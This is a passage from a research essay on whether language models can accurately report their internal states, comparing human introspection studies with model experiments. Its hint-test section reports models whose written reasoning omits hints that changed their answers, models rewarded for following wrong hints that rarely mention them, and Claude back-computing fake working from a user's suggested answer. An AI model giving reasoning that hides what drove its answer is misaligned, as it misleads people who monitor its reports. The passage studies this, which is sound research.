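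If models could find and control the relevant state, the first two versions should have pushed their activations in opposite directions. In the main sentiment test, the activations instead became more positive in all three versions, including the one with random scores. The models' answers also became more positive when the experimenters asked whether the sentence was positive or negative. Across four models and three datasets, some differences between the versions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

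This experiment tests control, which may be harder than reporting. For example, someone can feel her heart racing without being able to slow it down. But the experiment does show why the random version matters. A researcher who had run only the version that rewarded positive activations might have concluded that the models were learning to control their activations.

### Nissan or Fiat

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, applied the biofeedback design to competing answers in a model's reasoning. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions that came with a false suggestion. For example, they told the models that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, and then asked who manufactured it. The models had learned that it was Nissan, so each had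 two competing answers. The researchers call these answers beliefs and measure how dominant each one is while the model reasons toward a reply.

To measure this, they take the activations at one position and layer, and insert them into a separate run in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Nissan, the original activations count as encoding Nissan. The dominance of a belief b during a reply is the share of positions and layers where this works:

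D(b) = (number of positions and layers that yield b) / (number of positions × number of layers)

The experimenters sorted the dominance scores into low, medium and high. They showed the model 30 questions labelled with these levels and asked it to predict the level for other questions. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Llama scored 0.46 for the true answer and 0.54 for the suggested one, while Gemma scored 0.48 and 0.42.

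Singh and colleagues trained two probes, each on the input embeddings of just two names from each question. One used the subject and the suggested answer, such as Infiniti QX and Fiat, and the other used the true and suggested answers. Neither probe received the rest of the prompt, so their input didn't show that the answers were in conflict. For Gemma's true answers, the better probe scored 0.57 against the model's 0.48. The levels weren't equally common in these test questions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a balanced set.

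| Accuracy on the balanced set | Llama, true answer | Llama, suggested answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Probe on subject and suggested answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Probe on true and suggested answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

A reader who knew nothing about a model's activations might be able to make fair predictions from the names in the prompt, because some names are much more common than others in training text. A model recalls facts about famous things more reliably, and is presumably less likely to change its answers about them when challenged.

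The probes' higher scores show that the names contain enough information to match the models' accuracy, which is sufficient for the objection. They don't show that the probes used the available information better than the models did, because the probes trained on 450 questions and the models were given only 30.

The baseline doesn't address another problem with the design. The experimenters measured dominance in an earlier run, while the model was reasoning about the question. In the prediction task, the model gives a level without reasoning about the question or answering it. The state it is supposed to report belongs to a different conversation, so it can't have read that state from the cache and at best predicted what its reasoning would be like.

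Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues do have one result that an input-only baseline can't match. They injected activations for the suggested answer while Gemma read a question, and Gemma then predicted high dominance for the suggestion on 47% of questions, up from 17%. The text of the prompt hadn't changed, so the prediction depends on something in the activations. But Singh and colleagues point out that Gemma may be computing its prediction directly from its representations of the two names. An injection that made Fiat more prominent would then raise the prediction, even if Gemma had no access to how strongly it "believed" in Fiat.

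### Questions that are hard for anyone

The same objection applies to a more familiar kind of self-report, a model's statement of how sure it is. When a model correctly predicts that it will get a question wrong, the reason may be that it has some access to what it knows, or that the question is about an obscure medieval treaty and most models would get it wrong.

The psychologist Asher Koriat raised a similar doubt about people. He argued that they infer what they know from cues, such as how familiar the topic seems, rather than by looking directly into memory. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, cite his 1993 work for several other cues, including how much information comes to mind and how accessible and vivid it is.

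Some of these cues are more private than others. Anyone can tell that a question about an obscure treaty is probably hard, but if a date comes to mind as soon as someone hears the question, only she has that cue. The date may be wrong, but confidence based on such cues could still give her an advantage over outsiders without any direct reading of memory. A model might do something equivalent by starting to compute an answer and registering how strongly one candidate stands out, which would be a form of self-simulation.

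Seo and colleagues make a similar distinction between information about the question and information about the model. They study classifiers that use a model's activations to predict, before it answers, whether it will be right. Such a classifier can succeed by detecting the question's subject, if the model is good at science and bad at history. It can also use the question's form, because a model that guesses will get at least half of two-choice questions right.

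SelfAware, one dataset they criticise, is an extreme case. It tests whether models recognise questions they can't answer, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The dataset labels that question unanswerable for every model, however much the model knows about mountains, so getting the label right requires only reading comprehension, not self-knowledge.

Seo and colleagues estimate how much the question contributes to a classifier's performance, then subtract it from the total. They find that existing methods rely heavily on the question. Suppose a classifier is 20 points better than chance, and information about the question accounts for 15 of them. The remaining 5 are attributed to the model's own state. But the two sources may overlap, so the remainder measures what self-knowledge adds to the question, which may be less than the self-knowledge the model has. If the model's state would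 have been worth 12 points by itself, the subtraction would still leave only 5, because the question already accounts for the other 7.

### Another model's guess

A more direct approach is to ask a second model. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models. This is probably because of its general knowledge, since Qwen gets more of the questions right and can more easily spot a wrong answer.

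When Xiao and colleagues hid the answers, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether they are right.

These two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama gets about 78.3% of the questions right, so always predicting that Llama will be right would score about the same. Two predictors that had learned almost nothing would also get similar scores.

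Xiao and colleagues' other results give better evidence that models find the same questions hard. They trained one predictor on the records of eight models and compared it with predictors trained only on the model they were judging. Without seeing any answers, the general predictor was about 2 points more accurate, apparently because the other models' successes and failures helped it predict each model's own. This shows that shared difficulty predicts much of a model's success, but it doesn't test for self-knowledge, because all the predictors in this comparison started from the same model, Qwen3-8B.

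### Where the models disagree

If two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, each can predict the other well just by predicting itself. Any private knowledge would matter mainly on the questions where they differ, so Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) look at those questions separately in *Masked by Consensus*.

They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations recorded while either that model or another one read the question. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The classifiers are judged by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong. AUC avoids the problem with Xiao's accuracy figures because always predicting success gives an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

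On the full set of questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so an advantage that exists only where models differ would be easy to miss. For example, if models differed on 200 of 1,000 questions, 5 extra correct predictions per 100 differences would raise overall accuracy by only 1 percentage point.

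On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations predicted its success better than another model's did. The advantage was about 5% and appeared for all three models on all three factual datasets. There was no advantage in maths. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that factual questions depend on what a particular model can retrieve from memory. The advantage grows from the early and middle layers onwards, which fits that explanation. Any model may find it easier to judge the difficulty of a maths problem.

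Choosing only questions on which the models disagree also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. Suppose the classifier uses Gemma's activations to predict Llama's success. A sign that Gemma knows the answer is normally a good sign for Llama too, but on these questions Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right. Part of the gap may therefore arise because Gemma's activations are misleading, rather than because Llama's are especially informative. That explanation still requires Gemma's activations to contain information about what Gemma in particular knows.

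This is the best evidence here that models have private information about their own knowledge, but it comes from classifiers that the experimenters trained. It shows that the activations contain the information, but doesn't show that a model uses it when asked how sure it is. For instance, when Xiao and colleagues asked Llama3-70B, without extra training, whether its answers were correct, the probability it gave to "yes" had an AUC of only 0.584.

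Asking a model to state how sure it is may not be the best test, because models have read a great deal of human talk about being sure and unsure. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) borrows an approach from animal research and has the model make a decision instead. In its Delegate Game, the model first sees how a teammate did on similar questions. It then answers each question itself or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right answers for the team as possible.

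A game like this removes the need to interpret what the model says about its confidence, but a model could still play well by passing its teammate every question that looks hard for anyone. This strategy works if the teammate gets 60% right regardless of difficulty, and it takes no self-knowledge. The game would be more informative if the teammate were another model that found the same questions hard. Passing on hard questions would then gain little, and the model would have to identify the ones that it in particular was likely to get wrong. Experimenters could also let a third model decide when to delegate, using the same record, and see whether the team does any worse.

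## Reconstructing reasons after the fact

An experimenter can check a model's stated confidence against how often the model is right. Its stated reasons are harder to check because nobody has a list of the true causes of its answers, and both people and models can find a plausible reason for almost any answer, whatever produced it. Psychologists faced the same problem with people decades ago.

Suppose someone asks a man why he enjoyed a party, and he says he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, doubt that he learned this by examining his enjoyment. He may have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, settled on the company as the obvious answer, and checked only that nobody he strongly disliked was there. This is post hoc reconstruction, which uses a general theory of what causes this kind of behaviour and a few facts about the occasion.

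People learn some of these theories from their culture, which has rules, such as stopping when the light changes, and looser expectations, such as that flowers please people. They form others from experience, as when a golfer notices that she is always grouchy after a bad round. When they have nothing better, they can pick a cause that resembles the effect. A language model's training text is full of explanations of all these kinds.

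Reconstructed explanations are often right because the theories behind them are often right. Suppose a model makes a hundred choices between flats, and ceiling height decides 90 of them while the order of the listings decides the other ten. A model that always cites ceiling height is right 90% of the time, while a model that reads its own decision process but misreads it one time in five is right 80% of the time. The first model is more accurate overall, even though it would still cite ceiling height if ceiling height had never mattered. It does worse only on the ten choices decided by listing order, where it is always wrong and the second model is still right 80% of the time.

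### Four identical pairs of stockings

In what seemed to be a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson aren't sure why position had an effect, but they suggest that people looked from left to right and held off choosing, as shoppers do.

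In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the target word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

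When the experimenters asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. To see whether these reports reflected any awareness, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. For example, if 8 of 40 students with the cue say "Tide" and 4 would have said it anyway, the cue changed 4 answers. If 10 students report an influence, the ratio is 250%. The real ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, depending on the word. Even a ratio of 100% wouldn't show much, because nobody can tell whether the 4 students who report an influence are the 4 whom the cue influenced.

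People also report causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed some students a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. In an experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and within about 45 seconds they typically thought of making a pendulum. After persistent questioning, slightly under a third mentioned the swinging cord. But Maier had shown some people a useless hint beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. The weight on a cord looked more like the solution, so the people who correctly mentioned the swinging cord may also have just picked a plausible cause.

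Nisbett and Wilson say they chose these cases because they expected people to be wrong, so the cases don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add that the plan mostly failed, because they were no better at predicting what would influence people than the people were at reporting it.

### When observers give the same reasons

If people explain themselves by applying general theories, anyone who shares those theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor, and the experimenters varied five details. Four were in the file, which might say that she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on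 four qualities and said how each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who hadn't read the file answered questions such as how someone's attractiveness would influence their liking for her.

The experimenters knew the true average effect of each detail from the difference between readers who had received it and readers who hadn't.

| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects |
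|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 0.89 | -0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers explained their judgements of intelligence very well, probably because everyone knows that academic credentials are supposed to count. But the observers' guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects, so having made the judgements gave the readers no advantage in explaining them. Both groups did badly on the other three qualities. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than one from an observer given just a general description of the situation. They quote Bem, who had argued from a similar match between participants and observers that nobody needs to assume a private source of knowledge.

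The main reply is that two people can reach the same answer in different ways. If credentials did raise a reader's estimate of the applicant's intelligence, a reader with perfect insight and an observer with a good theory would each say so. Both accounts therefore predict that the two will agree.

This reply is strong for intelligence but weaker for the other qualities. If readers had insight into what made them like the applicant, their reports should have moved away from the observers' guesses and towards the true effects. The correlations suggest they didn't. However, each correlation was apparently calculated from only five points, one for each detail. If those details are treated as a sample of all the details a file might contain, a correlation of -0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.94 to 0.79.

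Averaging also helps the observers. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant one point more and the other half one point less. The average effect is zero, so an observer who says that spilled coffee has no effect matches the average exactly but is wrong about every reader. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so she never saw the comparison that defines the true effect. Critics who reanalysed the data argued that the readers showed some access to their own judgements.

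A later paper, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people how much weight they had given each attribute of the options and compared their answers with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of people also correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times the rate expected by chance. A group of decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their weights.

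That is good evidence that people have some ability to explain their choices, but a high correlation can still come from reconstruction. Nisbett and Wilson discuss older studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists gave partly accurate weights for their own judgements. These professionals had learned in training how much each factor ought to count, and could probably have stated the weights before seeing any cases. Nisbett and Wilson suggest asking them what weights they were taught, or what weights an average colleague would use. Their reports about their own weights show insight only if they predict the actual weights better than these other answers do.

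People may explain their own reactions better than an observer can because they know private facts about themselves. For example, someone who knows that she loathes being slapped on the back by strangers can better explain why she disliked a stranger who did it. Nisbett and Wilson count this as access to content, meaning facts, sensations and plans, and they grant that people have plenty of it. She could still be inferring the cause of her dislike from her general knowledge of herself, and a model with stored facts about its own habits could do the same.

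### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Some experiments show reconstruction more directly, because the speaker can't have had access to the cause. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In most of these patients only the left half can talk, and each half sees only the opposite side of the visual field. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of one patient, known as P.S., and a snowy scene to his right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel.

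P.S., a split-brain patient, chose a picture of a shovel because one half of his brain had seen a snow scene. The half that could speak had seen only a chicken claw. When asked about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He stated this as fact. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations the interpreter, and came to think that it works in everyone. The patient's answer shows that a brain can produce a fluent reason with no access to the cause, but not that an intact brain does so when it has better information.

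In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) studied people with intact brains. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting people who claimed afterwards to have noticed something. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

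One man was handed the photograph he had rejected and said he had chosen it partly because he liked earrings. The woman he had actually chosen wore none, so earrings can't have been his reason. The researchers found that people's explanations were about equally detailed, emotional and confident whether or not the photographs had been swapped.

Participants' explanations for their real choices resembled the ones they made up for the swapped photographs, but similar explanations may be produced in different ways, so the resemblance doesn't show that they made up both. A few participants gave reasons that fitted the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. They may have remembered something of their real reason without noticing that the photograph had changed.

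### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers studying people usually have to infer the true cause from differences in behaviour, but those studying a language model can also look for it inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a replacement for part of the network from units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, and tested the results by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

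When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. One path estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, giving a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

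Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it got 95. Claude said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the tracing had shown no sign of it. The researchers traced the answer again in the conversation that included the question about method, and found the same rough and last-digit paths.

Training explains the mismatch fairly well. Claude learned to describe addition by imitating text in which people carry the 1. It learned to add because training adjusted its parameters to produce correct sums, by whatever method worked. Training didn't have to connect the two skills. The same description would have been true if Claude had written out the carrying step by step before answering.

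The description is partly true, because Claude does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. The question is also ambiguous, and Claude may have taken it as a request for a method. An adult who knows by heart that six sevens are 42 might likewise explain how to work it out if a child asked how she got the answer. Asking Claude which steps it had and hadn't used would have been a harder test.

Lindsey and colleagues say the tracing gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and it could have missed a circuit for carrying. But they confirmed that the last-digit features matter in a related case, where Claude completes a citation by adding a journal's volume number, 36, to the year 1959. When they replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, Claude's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

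The same replacement could test Claude's account of an ordinary sum. Suppose it made Claude answer 98 for 36 plus 59. If Claude could read how it had reached the answer, it might mention adding two nines. If it were reconstructing its method, it would have only the visible numbers to work with, so it would probably either notice the mistake or describe a carrying method that doesn't lead to 98.

### Hints that change the answer

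Tracing a network takes a lot of work for each prompt. A hint test takes less, and it works on models whose insides researchers can't see. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question with and without a cue that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option with the cue, the experimenter checks whether its written reasoning mentions the cue. This is easier with a model than with a person, because a model can answer the same question again with no memory of the first time.

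In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this method on GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model. One cue was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always A, and another was a remark by the user suggesting an answer. These cues lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer the cue pointed to, and only one mentioned the cue.

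In one of their examples, a model had to say whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence. Normally it reasoned that Rooney was a soccer player and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and called the sentence plausible. In another run, it first saw examples whose answer was always A, and "implausible" was option A for the Rooney question. It still said that Rooney was a soccer player, but then argued that "the eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf, and chose A.

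Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message claiming the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. For the message about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

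Some answers change by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. If a model moves to the hinted option with probability p and to some other unhinted option with probability q, and there are n options, the share of moves that the hint explains is

1 - q / ((n - 2)·p)

For example, suppose a model answering four-option questions switches to the hinted option 30% of the time and to one of the two remaining options 8% of the time, an average of 4% each. Chance would then account for about 4 of the 30 points, so the hint explains 87% of the switches to the hinted option. If the model mentions the hint in 20% of those switches, the corrected rate is 23%.

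Claude's reasoning was longer when it left out the hint, averaging about 2,060 tokens compared with about 1,440 when it mentioned the hint, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

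A hint test shows that the hint changed the model's answer and that the model's stated reason doesn't mention the hint. The model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning isn't strictly an explanation after the fact. But if the hint has already made one answer very likely, the model can write reasoning that leads to that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from an answer the user had suggested. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23423, which Claude couldn't calculate directly, by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Tracing its computation showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5, and suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the number away from 0.8. When the user suggested a different final answer, Claude's working led to that answer instead. On an easier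 problem, where Claude could find the square root itself, the user's suggestion didn't change the result.

Models may be less likely to leave out a hint when they have to work through it in writing. In a 2025 follow-up, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder to use, so that models had to calculate the answer from them. The models then nearly always wrote about the hint. That makes written reasoning more useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that models have better access to their internal states, since they can read about the hint in their own text.

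### Why the cause goes missing

A model's explanation can leave out the real cause because the model has no access to it, because it has access but doesn't mention it, or because it gives a reason that was true of another part of the process.

P.S. clearly lacked access, but a model that has just seen a hint can usually repeat it when asked, because the hint is in its prompt. The model may still have no access to the hint's effect on its answer. Similarly, the students who named Tide remembered "ocean-moon" but apparently had no idea that it had influenced them. If a hint raises the score of option A without leaving a readable trace of what raised it, the model could describe the hint in full and still be unable to report its influence.

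A model is more likely to leave out an influence it has access to when it has a reason to keep quiet or has not considered the question. Training may also have taught it to write explanations that look like worked solutions, which rarely include "the user seemed to want A". *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes a way to tell whether people leave something out of a report because they aren't attending to it. People tend to like familiar things, but typically don't cite familiarity as a reason. If training in attending to their own minds led them to report familiarity's influence more accurately, they must have been able to become aware of it all along.

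In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice blindness experiment with the swapped photographs, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The interview may have helped them remember their reasons or only the face, but either way they could report much more than an ordinary question would have revealed.

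The nearest equivalent for a model is to ask directly whether the hint influenced its answer. If it answers yes, it may still be reconstructing, as the students who blamed the power saw did, because the question has supplied a plausible cause. So the experimenter also has to ask on trials where the hint was present but made no difference. A model with access to what influenced its answer should answer yes much more often when the hint changed that answer. If it answers yes equally often whether or not the hint mattered, it is probably judging only that hints tend to influence people.

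The remaining possibility is that the stated reason was true of the decision process but not of what caused it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends the people who chose stockings on these grounds, arguing that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper who said she picked her pair because it seemed sheerer may have been right. The pair's position could have made it seem sheerer without her considering its position.

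That defence works only if the last pair did seem sheerer to her before she chose it, which the experiment didn't measure. She might equally have chosen it first and looked for a reason afterwards. The defence also limits introspection to the considerations a person was aware of, so introspection can be trustworthy and still miss what caused the choice. Someone who asks for an explanation of a model's behaviour usually wants to know the cause.

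Researchers can sometimes check whether a model's stated reasons affected its answer. In the Rooney example, the worked examples may have biased the model towards A, and its argument about American football may then have strengthened that bias. An experimenter could delete the argument and have the model answer immediately. If the model then chooses A less often, the argument contributed to the error but didn't start it. If it chooses A just as often, the argument had no effect on its choice.

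A single report can also mix insight with reconstruction. In one of Lindsey's injection experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly linked an injected pattern for capital letters to loudness or shouting. It also called the pattern overly intense and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey can verify the detection and the concept, but he thinks the rest may be embellishment prompted by the wording of the question. Models that guess the wrong concept in these experiments can sound just as specific.

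### Giving the model an unlikely reason

An experimenter can tell an accurate reconstruction from accurate insight only when a good theory wouldn't suggest the real cause. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment was such a case, and the choice between two flats can be made into another.

Suppose flat A has more floor area, flat B has a higher ceiling, and the model's preferences for them are about equal. When the listing for B comes second, the model chooses B. In a new conversation with the listings reversed, it chooses A. Only the order changed, so the order decided the choice. In each conversation, the experimenter asks the model which factor mattered most, and the options are the five attributes and the order of the listings. Including the order as an option helps rule out the possibility that the model has the right answer but omits it as too minor to mention.

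A model that reconstructs its reason will look for what is good about the flat it chose. It will cite ceiling height when it chooses B and floor area when it chooses A, so its stated priorities will reverse when the experimenter swaps the listings. A model with insight into its choice will cite the order both times. For comparison, the experimenter also uses pairs where the model chooses the same flat whichever is listed second.

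The percentages below are invented. They show how often each kind of model would name the order as the reason.

| Model | Order decided the choice | Order made no difference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs a plausible reason | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Has imperfect insight | 80% | 5% | 75 points |
| Always tends to blame the order | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The third row is included because a model could appear to have insight on the first kind of pair just by assuming that order biases its choices. This is plausible, since language models are trained on text about their tendency to favour options in certain positions. A better-informed model might infer that order matters mainly when two flats are nearly equal and name order only for close pairs, which would produce a gap without any insight.

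The experimenter can reduce this problem by comparing pairs that are equally close, some where the order decided the choice and some where it didn't. The experimenter should also show a second model the listings and the choice, and ask it the same question about the first model. If the second model names the order on 30% of the pairs where it mattered and 5% of the others, its gap is 25 points. The first model's gap is 75 points, so the second model's theory can't explain the remaining 50. A surer remedy is to assign the causes at random, as Plunkett and colleagues do with preference weights.

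Even if the model did much better than the outsider, that would only rule out reconstruction from shared knowledge. The model could still have found the cause by self-simulation, silently rerunning the choice with the listings in the other order.

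## Reports about trained preferences and habits

Fine-tuning lets an experimenter test whether a model can report how it decides, not just predict what it will say next. The experimenter picks a rule for making choices, trains the model on examples that follow the rule but never state it, then asks the model to state the rule and checks its answer.

### Macbeth buys a flat

Plunkett and colleagues did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 shoppers with names such as Macbeth and Thor. Macbeth always chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators, and each shopper's choices followed five randomly drawn attribute weights. They trained each model on 50 choices by each shopper, 5,000 in all. A typical example contained an instruction to imagine being Macbeth, descriptions of two flats, and the one he would choose. The weights never appeared in the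 training text.

The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each shopper. They used logistic regression, which finds the weights that best explain a series of either-or choices, to estimate the weights the models had learned. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

The researchers had each model weigh a new pair of options in a fresh conversation and write down only the weights. They did this ten times per shopper and averaged the answers. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The models' real accuracy may be somewhat higher, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of the five learned weights, and errors in the estimates lower the correlation.

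The weights were random, so a model couldn't guess them by common sense. But the training didn't work perfectly, and the models may have kept some of their ordinary preferences, which a model could guess that way. Plunkett and colleagues therefore put the same questions to the original models, which had never seen the shoppers' choices. The original models' answers correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and -0.01.

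The check matters because models can use common sense to report their preferences fairly accurately when nobody has randomised those preferences. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Qwen3 family of open models and found that all but the smallest gave better-than-chance reports before any preference training. They suspect that the same common sense shaped both the models' choices and their reports.

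The original models are a weak comparison, though, because they had no evidence about Macbeth. A friend who had watched him choose 50 flats could buy one for him and tell an estate agent that he hates high ceilings, relying on evidence rather than introspection. The fine-tuned model has had much the same evidence, so it may have learned about a character called Macbeth and be describing him, even though the question tells it to imagine being him.

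In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report more accurately by fine-tuning them on correct reports for half the shoppers. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini.

A third experiment tested whether the improvement carried over to preferences the models had not been trained to have. The researchers introduced 100 new shoppers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and had the models judge what each one would like. Training on reports about the old shoppers raised the correlation for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

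So the training did more than improve reports about planted preferences. But Jean Valjean's weights are whatever the model treats as plausible, not random numbers. Another model could probably guess many of them, so the right comparison would be with an outsider's guesses. The models may also have learned to use the scale better. If a model's real weights are +80 for size and -60 for price, and it reports 80 and 60 because both affect its choices, the report has the priorities right but one sign wrong, and fixing that doesn't require a few thousand correct examples.

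Models can also give poor reports of untrained preferences. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that two models' choices followed a pattern the researchers could recover, but the attributes the models named only partly matched the ones that drove the choices.

### Could a model simulate its way to the weights?

Plunkett and colleagues think their result goes further than the self-prediction experiments of Binder and colleagues. A model can find its response by simulating itself, but it can't find the weights it gives different factors when making a choice, because those aren't part of the response.

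That is true of one simulated choice, but the researchers recovered the weights from the models' choices alone. A model that could rerun enough choices internally could, in principle, do the same.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are -60 for ceiling height and +30 for floor area, with both attributes scaled from 0 to 1. The model imagines a flat A whose ceiling is 0.5 higher than B's and whose floor area is 0.8 larger. A's advantage is

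-60 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.8 = -6

so B wins. It then imagines an A whose ceiling is 0.4 higher and whose floor area is 1.0 larger. The advantage is now +6, and A wins. From these two results, the model could work out that ceilings matter between 1.6 and 2.5 times as much as floor area, and that Macbeth dislikes high ones if he likes space. The real ratio is 2. Each further choice can at best halve the remaining range. With five attributes there are four such ratios to find, so this method might take twenty choices or more.

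A much faster method uses how strongly the model favours the winner, which the network already computes as a probability. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A are a tenth of its advantage. If A differs from B only in having a ceiling 0.5 higher, the log-odds are -3 and A's probability is about 5%. If A differs only in having 0.5 more floor area, the log-odds are 1.5 and the probability is about 82%. Dividing each log-odds by 0.5 gives -6 and 3, which have the correct ratio and signs. This method needs only one comparison per attribute.

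The model has enough forward passes for that. A reply that names five attributes and gives each a number probably takes at least 20 tokens, with one pass for each. Just before writing the number for ceiling height, the model could compare two imagined flats that differ only in their ceilings. It would have to represent the flats in its early layers, weigh them in the middle ones, and turn the result into a number in the late ones. That is a lot of computation for one pass, but the model can do some of it at earlier tokens and keep the results in the cache.

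Blandfort and Pawar found that training barely improved models' predictions of how often they behave in a certain way. This is some evidence that models don't tally many silent reruns, but it doesn't rule out the faster method, which needs no tally.

The model may not need to imagine flats. To choose between the flats in the prompt, the network has to weight the differences in ceiling height, floor area and so on, and combine them. If it computes these weighted differences separately, later layers might use them to report the weights. That would be much closer to direct access than to self-simulation.

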